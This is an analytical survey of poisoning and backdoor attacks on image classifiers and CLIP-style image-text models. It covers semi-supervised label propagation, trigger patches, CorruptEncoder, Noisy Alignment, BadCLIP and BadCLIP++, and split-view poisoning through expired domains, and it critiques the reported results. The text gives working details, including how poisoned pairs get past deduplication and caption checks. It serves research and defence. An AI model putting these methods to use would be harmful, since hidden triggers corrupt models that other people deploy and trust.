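### Spreading a guessed label

In *semi-supervised learning*, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers often test it on CIFAR-10 by keeping the labels of only 40 or 250 of its 50,000 images. In the best recent methods, the model predicts a label for each unlabelled image, then trains on that prediction. One of these methods, UDA, uses a prediction only if the model is at least 95% confident in it.

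Carlini's attack plants a series of guesses that lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain picture of a dog, $x^*$, a bird. The attacker finds a picture $x'$ that the victim has correctly labelled "bird" and blends the two pixel by pixel:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the result is the bird, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the dog. The attacker adds a series of these blends, including the unaltered dog, to the unlabelled data. With 50 evenly spaced pictures, each differs from the next by about 2% of the total change. Training then proceeds as follows:

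1. The model learns from the labelled example that $x'$ is a bird.
2. The next picture in the series is almost identical to $x'$, and a neural network usually gives similar answers for similar pictures. Data augmentation strengthens this tendency, because the model also trains on slightly altered copies. Its confidence that the second picture is a bird therefore rises.
3. Once the confidence is high enough, the training algorithm treats "bird" as the second picture's label. Training on that label raises the model's confidence that the third picture is a bird.
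4. The label spreads along the series in this way until it reaches the dog.

Carlini recorded the model's predictions throughout one training run. At the start, the model gave every poisoned picture a 10% chance of belonging to the attacker's class, the same as a random guess among ten classes. After about ten passes through the data, it recognized the labelled picture, and by the 80th pass it also gave the target the false label.

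The label can stop spreading before it reaches the target if the blended pictures are too far apart. In one test with few blends near the target, the label usually spread about 90% of the way, and all eight attacks failed at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The best spacing put three times as many blends near the labelled example as near the target, and seven of eight attacks succeeded at the same rate.

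Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. The lower rate is about 50 images in CIFAR-10, 100 in STL-10 (another set of object photographs) and 600 in SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each combination of dataset, method and rate had only eight attempts, because a single training run could take days. A larger experiment trained 1,600 models with half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time, and 51% of its attacks succeeded. The false labels "bird" and "cat" worked about 85% of the time, and "horse" only 25%. Carlini could not explain why some pictures were much easier to attack than others.

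More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack rarely worked on four older methods that reached roughly 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded over 80% of the time on the three modern ones. When Carlini deliberately weakened the modern methods, the attack worked less often on them too. He attributes this to better methods learning more from unlabelled data, which includes the attacker's pictures. Giving the model more real labels sometimes made the attack less successful. With the MixMatch method, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the success rate from five in eight to one in eight. With FixMatch, the most accurate method, the attack succeeded seven times in eight with either number of labels.

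The original attack requires the attacker to know at least one of the victim's labelled examples. A modified attack without this requirement succeeded about half the time with 1% of the images poisoned (about 500 in CIFAR-10). The target always got a wrong label, but often not the one the attacker wanted. Sometimes the model first became confident about a blend in the middle of the series, and the label it gave that blend spread in both directions.

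Carlini contrasts his 0.1% poisoning rate with the 1% that clean-label attacks on labelled data had needed. That comparison holds for CIFAR-10, but Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching poisoned only 0.05% of ImageNet, so attacking unlabelled data does not always require less poison. The clearer advantage is simplicity, since the basic attack needs only two pictures and a way to blend them, without optimization or a copy of the victim's network. The blends look like double exposures, which a person could easily reject. A version that used an image generator to produce more natural intermediate pictures worked in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned.

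### A trigger on pictures of one category

*Self-supervised learning* trains an encoder without labels. One form is contrastive learning on pairs of crops. Some related methods match the two crops without pushing other pictures apart.

Saha and colleagues put a backdoor into such encoders by pasting a trigger, a small square of random colours, onto pictures of one category, such as Rottweilers. The backdoor carries over to a classifier later built on the encoder, even if that classifier trains only on clean, correctly labelled images.

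In their explanation, a dog looks different in the two crops, since one may show its head and the other its back, but the trigger looks nearly the same in both. The encoder can therefore make the two embeddings match by learning to detect the trigger. Because the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, its embedding ends up close to theirs, and the later classifier labels that whole region "Rottweiler".

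Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 randomly chosen classes. It has about 127,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, according to *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), a paper on removing such backdoors. They poisoned half the images in one category, or about 650 images (0.5% of the set), by adding a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels at a random position. They did this for ten pairs of category and trigger. They then trained the classifier on 1% of the labelled images.

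The reported results are counts of validation pictures that the classifier wrongly assigned to the attacker's category. Dividing each count by the 4,950 validation pictures from other categories gives a rough success rate.

| Training method | Does it match two views of a picture? | Wrongly assigned pictures with the trigger (average) | Share of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Yes | 1,442 | 29% |
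| MSF | Yes | 830 | 17% |
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 461 | 9% |
| MAE | No | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet | No | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw | No | 58 | 1% |

With clean encoders, the average count was below 50 for every method. The poisoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The counts varied widely by category, however. With MSF, the count was 14 when the category was Rottweiler and 2,520 when it was ambulance.

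The attack worked only on methods that match two views of an image, which supports the explanation. Its failure on Jigsaw and RotNet is weak evidence, because their classifiers were only about 20% accurate even on clean images. The attack also failed on MAE, which was 64% accurate, but the victim retrained MAE's whole network instead of just adding a classifier, and that may have weakened the backdoor.

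The trigger also has to appear only on pictures from one category. When Saha and colleagues put it on 6,500 randomly chosen pictures, accuracy on triggered images fell by about 5 percentage points, only slightly more than when they put it on 650 pictures from a single category. The pictures' shared subject links the trigger to the category, as the label did in supervised poisoning.

Poisoning fewer images made the attack much weaker. With MoCo v2, poisoning the whole category (1% of the set) produced about 1,680 wrong assignments, while poisoning about 65 images (0.05%) had almost no effect. On the full ImageNet, the attackers poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler pictures, or 0.1% of the set. The model then misclassified about 1,000 images containing the trigger as Rottweilers, but also many as Dobermans and other breeds of dog.

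### Placing the object and the trigger in separate crops

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, argue that when a trigger is pasted onto a picture of a dog, most crops don't help the attack, because the encoder can match two crops of the same dog without linking the trigger to anything. Their attack, *CorruptEncoder*, builds pictures in which one crop is likely to show only the dog and the other only the trigger.

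The attacker cuts a dog out of a photograph, places it at one end of an unrelated background, and puts the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. For square crops with sides of length $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that a crop falls entirely on the dog's part of the picture, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the dog. The attacker chooses the layout that maximizes

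$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds,$$

where $S$ is the largest possible crop. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dog belongs at the edge and the trigger in the centre of the free area. They also find numerically that the background should be about twice as wide as the dog and equally high (or the other way round, if the two are stacked).

For example, suppose the dog fills the left half of a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high, and a 40-pixel trigger is in the centre of the right half. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels can start anywhere in an area of 300 by 100 pixels. It shows only the dog if it starts in the leftmost third of that area. It shows the whole trigger and none of the dog if it starts within a particular square of 60 by 60 pixels, which is 12% of the area. The probability that one crop shows the dog and the other the trigger is therefore

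$$2\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.12=0.08.$$

Over 200 passes through the data, each poisoned picture would produce such a pair about 16 times. If the trigger were in the top right corner instead, only one crop position would contain the whole trigger.

An experiment by Saha and colleagues seems to contradict this account. To test whether their attack worked because only one crop contained the trigger, they forced the trigger to appear in only one of the two views. The average number of wrong assignments dropped from 461 to 52, likely because the view with the trigger still showed the dog, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog and ignore the trigger. In CorruptEncoder's pictures, the crop with the trigger shows no dog, so the trigger is the only reliable clue to what the other crop contains.

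Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with Saha and colleagues' attack and with PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that also needs only a few pictures of the target category. For each attack, they trained encoders with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, using 650 poisoned images (0.5%), and trained classifiers for four tasks.

| Later task | Saha and colleagues | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
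| The same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 4.6% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Kinds of flowers | 1% | 44.4% | 89% |

CorruptEncoder used three photographs of the target category, while the attack by Saha and colleagues used 650. The low success rates in the second column are consistent with the 9% calculated from Saha and colleagues' own counts for MoCo v2, but their attack succeeded three times as often against BYOL.

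### Noisy Alignment

CorruptEncoder still relies on the trigger and the object appearing together in the right crops. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, call this co-occurrence fragile and think it is only half of what a strong backdoor needs. The encoder also has to learn to ignore everything else in a picture when the trigger is there. Otherwise, it may respond more strongly to a panda in a test picture than to the trigger, and the attack will fail.

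They describe this with two vectors. Let $u$ be the embedding of a picture from the target category, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of the panda with the trigger. Split $v$ into a part that points along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$v=\alpha u+v_\perp,\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

Earlier attacks mainly try to increase $\alpha$. Shrinking $v_\perp$, which represents the panda and its surroundings, also raises the similarity. If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\lVert v_\perp\rVert=0.8$, the similarity is 0.6. Reducing $\lVert v_\perp\rVert$ to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 without changing $\alpha$. An attacker who changed only $\alpha$ would have to quadruple it to get the same result.

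An attacker who controlled the training could directly match triggered pictures of all sorts with pictures of the target category. On ImageNet-100, such an attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time. Noisy Alignment imitates it with ordinary image files. The attacker puts the trigger in the centre of an unrelated picture and joins that picture to one of the target category, with no gap between them. Random cropping then often produces one crop of the triggered picture and one of the target picture, and training pulls their embeddings together. The layout resembles CorruptEncoder's, but Noisy Alignment uses a wide variety of whole pictures, so the encoder learns to ignore many different subjects.

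Chen and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images and four training methods. They used an improved version of CorruptEncoder, described below. BLTO, a rival attack, trains a separate network to generate its trigger.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder, improved | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
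| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Chen and colleagues claim an improvement of 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points over earlier attacks. The lower figure is for BYOL and excludes BLTO's 77.6%, which is higher than Noisy Alignment's result. They adjust BLTO's results downward because its triggers look so much like the target category that they often mislead a clean encoder too. The adjustment makes sense for measuring how much the poisoning contributes, but it would not matter to an attacker who only wants the wrong answer. On the other three training methods, Noisy Alignment leads by at least 13 points even without the adjustment.

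A larger problem is that the two comparisons give conflicting results for the older attacks. With MoCo v2, the attack by Saha and colleagues scored 5.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 50.9% here, while CorruptEncoder scored 96.2% in their test and 55.1% here. Both tests used the same number of poisoned images. One possible reason is that training lasted 200 passes in Zhang and colleagues' test and 300 here. Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. The triggers and the later classifiers also differed.

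Training without labels does not consistently make a model easier to poison. Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised classifier on the pictures that Saha and colleagues' method produces, with their correct labels. On ImageNet-100, the backdoor worked 25% of the time, less often than with any of the four self-supervised methods. On CIFAR-10, it worked 81% of the time with the supervised classifier and 40% to 69% of the time with the self-supervised methods.

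### What the attacker still needs

All the backdoor attacks need pictures of the target category. CorruptEncoder can work with three, but Noisy Alignment by default uses the same number of these pictures as poisoned images, about 650 on ImageNet-100. In tests on CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate kept rising until the attacker had roughly 1,000 pictures of the target category.

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment also depend on random cropping. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, CorruptEncoder's success rate dropped from 90% to 2%. Noisy Alignment's fell from 82% to under 1% in a similar test. A victim would have little reason to turn off cropping, because doing so also made the encoders much worse. In the Noisy Alignment test, accuracy on clean images fell from 66% to 36%.

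The attacker has no control over the later classifier either. For the attack to work, the classifier must include the target category and recognize the attacker's example of it. CorruptEncoder makes the trigger resemble three particular dogs, so if the classifier misclassifies those dogs, it gives images containing the trigger the same wrong label. Zhang and colleagues' improved version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore uses some of the poisoned images to link the three examples to other pictures of their category. With five such pictures, the success rate on pet breeds rose from 72% to 94%.

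An attack's success also depends on how closely the later task resembles the training data. Noisy Alignment's success rate with MoCo v2 fell from 85% to 77% when the later task used other ImageNet classes, to 59% on STL-10 and to 43% on CIFAR-10.

None of these experiments used a web-scale dataset. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need five million poisoned images in a dataset of a billion, whereas for image-text models Chen and colleagues cite a rate as low as one in a million. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred images might be enough in a much larger dataset, but their largest test used about 1,300 poisoned images among ImageNet's 1.3 million.

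## What changes when the attacker also chooses the captions?

Most backdoors in unlabelled image data need pictures of the target category, because only the pictures' shared subject can link the trigger to a class. An attacker who also chooses the captions can use any picture. If the attacker puts a patch on a random picture and captions it with a sentence about basketball, CLIP's training moves the picture's embedding toward basketball, whatever else the picture shows. Carlini and Terzis say they needed no new technical ideas to adapt the first attacks on supervised classifiers to image-text models.

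### One picture with many false captions

The targeted attack pairs one picture $x'$, say of a dog, with a set $C$ of captions for a wrong class, say basketball:

$$P=\{(x',c):c\in C\}$$

Three captions therefore make three poisoned pairs.

Carlini and Terzis tried two ways of finding captions. The simpler way is to search the dataset for every caption that contains the word "basketball". A few of the results are misleading, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most are good enough. The other way is to use the 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for zero-shot classification. If the victim uses those templates too, the poisoned captions are the same sentences that the victim will later compare with the picture.

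Dataset builders often delete duplicate images, which could remove most of the poisoned pairs. The attacker can get past a check for exact duplicates by adding faint random noise to each copy, and can disguise repeated captions by swapping or adding words. According to Carlini and Terzis, neither change weakens the attack.

### Which encoder moves?

A supervised classifier trained on a picture of a dog labelled "basketball" can lower its loss only by changing its prediction for that picture. CLIP can lower its loss by changing the embedding of either the picture or the caption, but an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder needs the picture's embedding to change.

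Carlini and Terzis pair the picture with varied captions so that the model will change the picture's embedding rather than the captions'. They argue that changing one picture's embedding is simpler than changing the embedding of every caption in the set.

A rough calculation supports their argument. Treat each embedding as a separate vector of length 1 that training can move freely. Let $u$ be the picture and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ the captions in its $K$ poisoned pairs. Training raises the total similarity $S=\sum_k u\cdot v_k$, and the directions that raise it fastest are

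$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial v_k}=u.$$

All the captions pull on the picture at once, while only the picture pulls on each caption. If ten captions each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a common "basketball" direction, and their differences from that direction cancel out, the total pull on the picture is $10\times 0.8=8$.

| Poisoned pairs | Pull on the picture | Pull on each different caption |
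|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 |
| Ten pairs that repeat one caption | 10 | 10 |
| Ten pairs with ten different captions | 8 | 1 |

Repeating one caption strengthens both pulls equally, so the caption is still as likely to move as the picture. With ten different captions, the picture moves eight times as far as any one caption.

In a real model the caption embeddings can't move independently, because one text encoder computes them all. A single change to how it handles the word "basketball" could move all ten. But the training set also contains ordinary pairs of basketball captions and basketball pictures, and moving all the captions' embeddings toward that of a dog picture would raise the loss on those pairs. The target picture had no ordinary pairs to limit its movement in the experiments, because it came from outside the training set and appeared only in poisoned pairs.

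The results suggest that poisoning does change the image's embedding. A linear probe uses only the image encoder, so changes to the captions' embeddings can't fool it. In the targeted attacks, Carlini and Terzis found that the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was.

### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. Their training data were the three million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, another collection of captioned web pictures. For each attack, they chose a random target picture and a random ImageNet class, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Training one model took about 100 GPU hours on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger. They needed only 32 models for this experiment because each model can be poisoned with several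 attacks that target different pictures.

With three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions (0.0001% of the dataset), zero-shot classification put the target picture in the attacker's class about 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among the 1,000 classes. The sample was 32 models, which gives a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the attack clearly works.

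On YFCC, poisoning at the same rate required 15 pairs and succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, although the attacker added five times as many pairs than on the smaller dataset and succeeded half as often. In both this experiment and the backdoor experiment, no poisoned model had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

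### Many patched pictures with false captions

For the backdoor, the attacker uses a different picture $x_i$ in each pair and adds the same patch $b$ to all of them:

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c):c\in C\}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the patch covers part of the picture. The patch is a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the area of a 224 by 224 picture. Since the pictures share only the patch and the captions share little besides the class, the model can lower its loss on all these pairs by learning to place any picture with the patch near basketball captions.

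Carlini and Terzis put the patch in the upper left corner, both in training and at test time, and took all captions from the dataset. Since they could test only one backdoor per model, they trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, using nearly 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The counts ranged from 150 to 1,500 poisoned pairs. (The text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but 150 pairs in three million is 0.005%, so a zero seems to have slipped in.)

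With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the backdoor succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification. Unlike the targeted attack, it sometimes worked against zero-shot classification but not against a linear probe, a difference Carlini and Terzis do not explain.

*CleanCLIP* reports that the method works equally well with triggers other than the checkerboard, including a pattern blended into the whole image and a slight warping of the image.

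### The backdoor z-score

Success rates vary so much between models that testing many versions of the attack would have cost too much. Carlini and Terzis therefore designed a steadier measure, the *backdoor z-score*, which shows how much more alike the embeddings of two pictures become when both carry the patch. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $x$ and $y$ random pictures, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary pictures. Then

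$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\cos\!\big(f(x\oplus b),f(y\oplus b)\big)-\operatorname{mean}\cos\!\big(f(x),f(y)\big)}{\sigma}.$$

In the paper's example, two ordinary pictures typically have a similarity of 0.1. After the attacker poisons 0.01% of the data, two pictures with the patch have a similarity of 0.78, which is five standard deviations higher, so $\sigma$ is about $(0.78-0.1)/5\approx 0.14$. The printed formula divides by the variance, $\sigma^2$, which would give a score of about 37 instead of 5, so the reported scores must use the standard deviation.

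They justify the measure by showing that a classifier is more likely to put two pictures in the same class when their embeddings are more similar. The scores also vary less than success rates, so eight models per condition were enough.

The z-score depends only on the image encoder, so a high score is good evidence that the poisoning changed that encoder. But it doesn't depend on the target class, so patched pictures could cluster in a place that the classifier does not associate with basketballs. This might also explain why linear probes sometimes resist the backdoor. Training pulls the patched pictures toward sentences about basketball, while a linear probe is trained on photographs of basketballs, whose embeddings may be somewhere else.

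Carlini and Terzis used the z-score to find the best place for the patch. They trained 80 models, eight for each combination of five poisoning rates and two placements. They expected a fixed corner to work better than random positions, because the model would have less to learn. It did with 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025%), where the fixed patch scored 2.5 and the randomly placed one scored nearly zero.

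Putting the patch in the same corner of every image worked better when there were few poisoned pairs, but random placement worked better above about 300. Beyond that point, adding more pairs helped the fixed patch only slightly but made random placement far more effective. The backdoor then also worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image.

A separate test with 75 pairs varied the patch size. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels did not work, but a 4 by 4 patch did. Success increased up to 16 by 16 pixels, and a 32 by 32 patch was no better and possibly worse.

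### Designing the patch

Before poisoning, CLIP does not associate a checkerboard patch with the target class. An attacker with a copy of the victim's model can instead design a patch that the model already associates with that class, as Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do in *BadCLIP*. They wanted the backdoor to survive later fine-tuning on clean data, and they reasoned that training would have to change the model less if the patch already resembled the target.

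They started with the CLIP model that OpenAI had published, kept its parameters fixed, and adjusted the pixels of a 16-by-16 patch. The target class was banana. For a single picture, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_t+\lambda_1\max\!\big(0,\;d(\text{patched},\text{banana})-\lambda_2\,d(\text{patched},\text{original})+\eta\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two pictures. The text term, $\mathcal{L}_t$, is the image side of CLIP's own loss. It is small when the patched picture lies close to captions about bananas and far from other captions. The other term compares the patched picture with a real photograph of a banana and with its own unpatched original. With the settings they chose ($\lambda_1=500$, $\lambda_2=1$ and $\eta=1$), this term reaches zero once the patched picture is closer to the banana than to the original by a margin of 1.

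Liang and colleagues then put the finished patch on 1,500 pictures and gave them real captions about bananas. A third were pictures for which the model already ranked "banana" second, a third were very unlike a banana, and the rest were random. They mixed these pairs into a set of 500,000 from Conceptual Captions and fine-tuned the published model on it for ten passes.

This differs from training CLIP from scratch. The model had already learned from 400 million pairs, and the poisoned ones came at the end, with no later training to dilute them. They made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning set but only about 0.0004% of all the pairs the model was trained on. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and publishes the finished model. They say the same pairs would also work as ordinary data poisoning, since the fine-tuning uses CLIP's standard loss. That is plausible, but results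 from fine-tuning a pretrained model are weak evidence for what 1,500 poisoned pairs would do among hundreds of millions in a full training run.

At first, the designed patch succeeded only slightly more often than a plain one (98.81% against 96.34%). After the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data with the method from *CleanCLIP*, the designed patch still worked 89.60% of the time, while the plain one worked only 17.13% of the time.

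The difference was even larger with a linear probe, where the designed patch succeeded 99.14% of the time and the plain patch 0.18%. The designed patch is meant to move pictures toward both sentences about the target and photographs of it, so this result fits the idea that a plain patch moves them only toward the sentences. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, because *BadCLIP++*, a later paper from a team with some of the same members, gives BadCLIP's success rate with a linear probe as 76.00%.

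Some of this success may come from the patch itself. Liang and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as one that fools the original model without any poisoning. The closer a patch comes to that ideal, the less we can infer from its success rate about the effect of the poisoned data.

### Less obvious captions

BadCLIP's captions describe a banana instead of the picture, so a filter that compares images with their captions could detect the mismatch. *BadCLIP++* keeps the original caption and inserts a description of the target at a random point. For example, "a red bicycle against a brick wall" might become "a red bicycle a ripe yellow banana against a brick wall".

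Using these mixed captions in BadCLIP, while keeping the patch, the number of poisoned pairs, and everything else the same, reduced the attack's success rate from 98.81% to 63.22%. The wording of the captions therefore accounts for more than a third of the original success rate.

The rest of *BadCLIP++* tries to make up for this loss. Its patch is a black-and-white grid that looks like a small QR code, placed at random positions. The attacker again designs it on a fixed copy of the published CLIP model. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th patched picture, $\bar v$ the average of these $n$ embeddings, $t_i$ the embedding of a banana description, and $\bar w$ the average embedding of real banana photographs. The attacker minimizes

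$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[0.1\,\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2-\cos(v_i,t_i)\Big]+\max\!\big(\lVert\bar v-\bar w\rVert^2-\epsilon,\;0\big).$$

The squared distance inside the sum pulls the patched pictures together, which is close to what the z-score measures. The cosine term pulls them toward banana descriptions. The last term moves the centre of the group toward real banana photographs and stops once the squared distance between them is below $\epsilon$.

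The attacker also selects which 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs to poison. They add one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair that brings the average embedding of the mixed captions closest to the average embedding of the banana descriptions. An attacker who controls training can also add two terms to CLIP's loss. One pulls the patched pictures toward their mixed captions, and the other discourages changes to parameters that matter for ordinary performance.

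| Version of the attack | Success rate in zero-shot classification |
|---|---|
| BadCLIP, captions fully replaced | 98.81% |
| BadCLIP, mixed captions | 63.22% |
| Patch also aims at the average banana photograph | 84.30% |
| Patch also draws the patched pictures together | 91.82% |
| Attacker also selects the pairs | 98.92% |
| Attacker also adds both terms to the training loss | 99.99% |

An attacker who can only supply data could carry out every version except the last. For that attacker, *BadCLIP++* offers less conspicuous captions than BadCLIP at about the same success rate, but its backdoor is somewhat easier to remove. After clean fine-tuning with the method from *CleanCLIP*, the backdoor still worked 81.13% of the time, compared with 89.60% for BadCLIP. When the attacker also controlled training, the BadCLIP++ backdoor worked 99.98% of the time.

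The attacker needs a model to design the patch on, and it may not be the victim's. *BadCLIP++* tests this by making poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and using them to attack other models, with a linear probe as the classifier. On a version of CLIP with a different kind of image encoder, the attack succeeded 98.74% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a plain patch. On three other image-text models, it succeeded 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 31% to 51% for the plain patch. Knowing the victim's exact model therefore helps but is not essential.

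The QR-style patch also did better when the researchers printed the triggers and photographed them in real scenes. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the plain patch. BadCLIP's patch never worked in this test, although it had succeeded almost every time on digital images.

These comparisons with a plain patch vary the captions as well as the patch design. In *BadCLIP++*, the pairs with a plain patch all have the caption "A photo of banana", while the designed patches come with varied captions. This may matter because, as in the earlier calculation, a caption shared by 1,500 different pictures receives 1,500 pulls while each picture receives only one, so training is more likely to move the caption. That would fool zero-shot classification but not a linear probe, and the plain patch scored 97.00% on zero-shot classification and 0.19% on the linear probe. Repeated captions can't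 be the whole explanation, since Carlini and Terzis sometimes saw the same pattern with varied captions. But a fair test of the patch designs would use the same set of captions for each.

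## Can control of image files alone poison a captioned web dataset?

Most of the largest image-text datasets contain only web addresses and captions, not the images. LAION (2023), a non-profit that publishes several such datasets, describes its datasets of more than 5.85 billion entries as links to the public web. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems.

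Each picture comes from whoever controls its address at the time of the download, who may not be the original owner. Domain registrations expire unless renewed, and someone else can then register the domain and answer requests for the old pictures with any file. Carlini and colleagues studied this form of split-view poisoning. The new owner can't edit the captions or add rows to the list, but doesn't have to guess when a victim will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new pictures.

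Attackers already buy lapsed domains for other purposes. For example, they have used the domains of defunct banks and of JavaScript libraries that other websites still load.

### How much of a dataset could someone take over?

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. Seven pair images with captions, and the three oldest pair photographs of faces with people's names. In May and August 2022, they used two data centres to look up every domain in the lists, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those held by speculators.

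The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The image counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, which are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% (about 190 images) |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% (4,400) |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% (2,600) |
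| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% (14,000) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% (204,000) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% (747,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% (232,000) |

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but even a new list has some. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before they finished.

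At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset (about 41,000 images in LAION-400M) for less than 60 US dollars a year. Carlini and colleagues note that many poisoning attacks need no more than this, and Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time when they poisoned 0.01% of Conceptual Captions. But all 300 of their poisoned captions named the same class. The cheapest 0.01% of images to control would have captions on many subjects, most of them useless for any one attack. An attacker who needs particular captions may therefore have to pay more.

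The figures are too low in another respect, because they count only expired domains. The owner of a working website can also replace its images, and so can anyone who breaks into it.

A swapped picture harms only people who download the listed images after the swap. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, starting in August 2022. They answered every request for a picture with an error message and poisoned nothing. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from web crawlers and other visitors that weren't downloading the datasets. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on that dataset's six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the visitor's requests to those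 domains also had to be for listed images.

By this strict test, Conceptual Captions had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The billion-image lists had fewer complete downloads, because people more often use smaller sets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics. These smaller sets inherit their addresses from the larger lists, including any that have changed hands. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs who was downloading or what models they went on to train.

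### Why a fixed caption does not protect the picture

Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to mistake a photograph of a dog for a basketball and controls three image addresses in a dataset's published list. The rows in this example are made up.

| Caption in the list | Picture when the list was made | Picture after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Kids playing basketball in the park" | Children on a court | The dog |
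| "Signed basketball in a glass case" | A ball on a stand | The dog |
| "Our basketball team at the 2009 final" | Twelve players | The dog |

Someone with paired access could add the same three mismatched pairs to a dataset by posting the dog's photograph with these captions, and training would pull the dog toward "basketball" just as strongly. The swap differs only in also removing three genuine pictures of basketball from the training set, which hardly matters when there are thousands of others.

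The captions needn't be worse either, since Carlini and Terzis also took many of theirs from the dataset. A split-view attacker can run the same search but can use only the results whose images are hosted on domains that are for sale.

Swapping an image after the dataset is compiled has an advantage over uploading a false image-caption pair beforehand. LAION-400M includes only pairs whose image and caption CLIP scored as similar enough, so a false pair would have to pass that check. A downloader would notice a swapped image only by repeating the check.

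The attacker may not have enough suitable captions. The banana attack in *CleanCLIP* used 1,500 images from Conceptual Captions. If their captions are spread evenly over the web, about 1% of them, or 16, are on expired domains. That is more than the three pairs Carlini and Terzis used to attack a single picture, but far fewer than the 300 they needed for a backdoor that worked half the time. If the word "banana" is equally common in LAION-400M, about 1,300 banana captions there are on expired domains. This is a rough estimate, and not every expired domain is for sale, but it suggests that fixed captions restrict a backdoor more than a targeted attack, and restrict both less in a larger dataset.

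An attacker who wants to change text can also use *frontrunning*, which means editing a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled snapshot. The edit then stays in the copy used for training even if a volunteer soon reverses it.

### A simulated attack on LAION-400M

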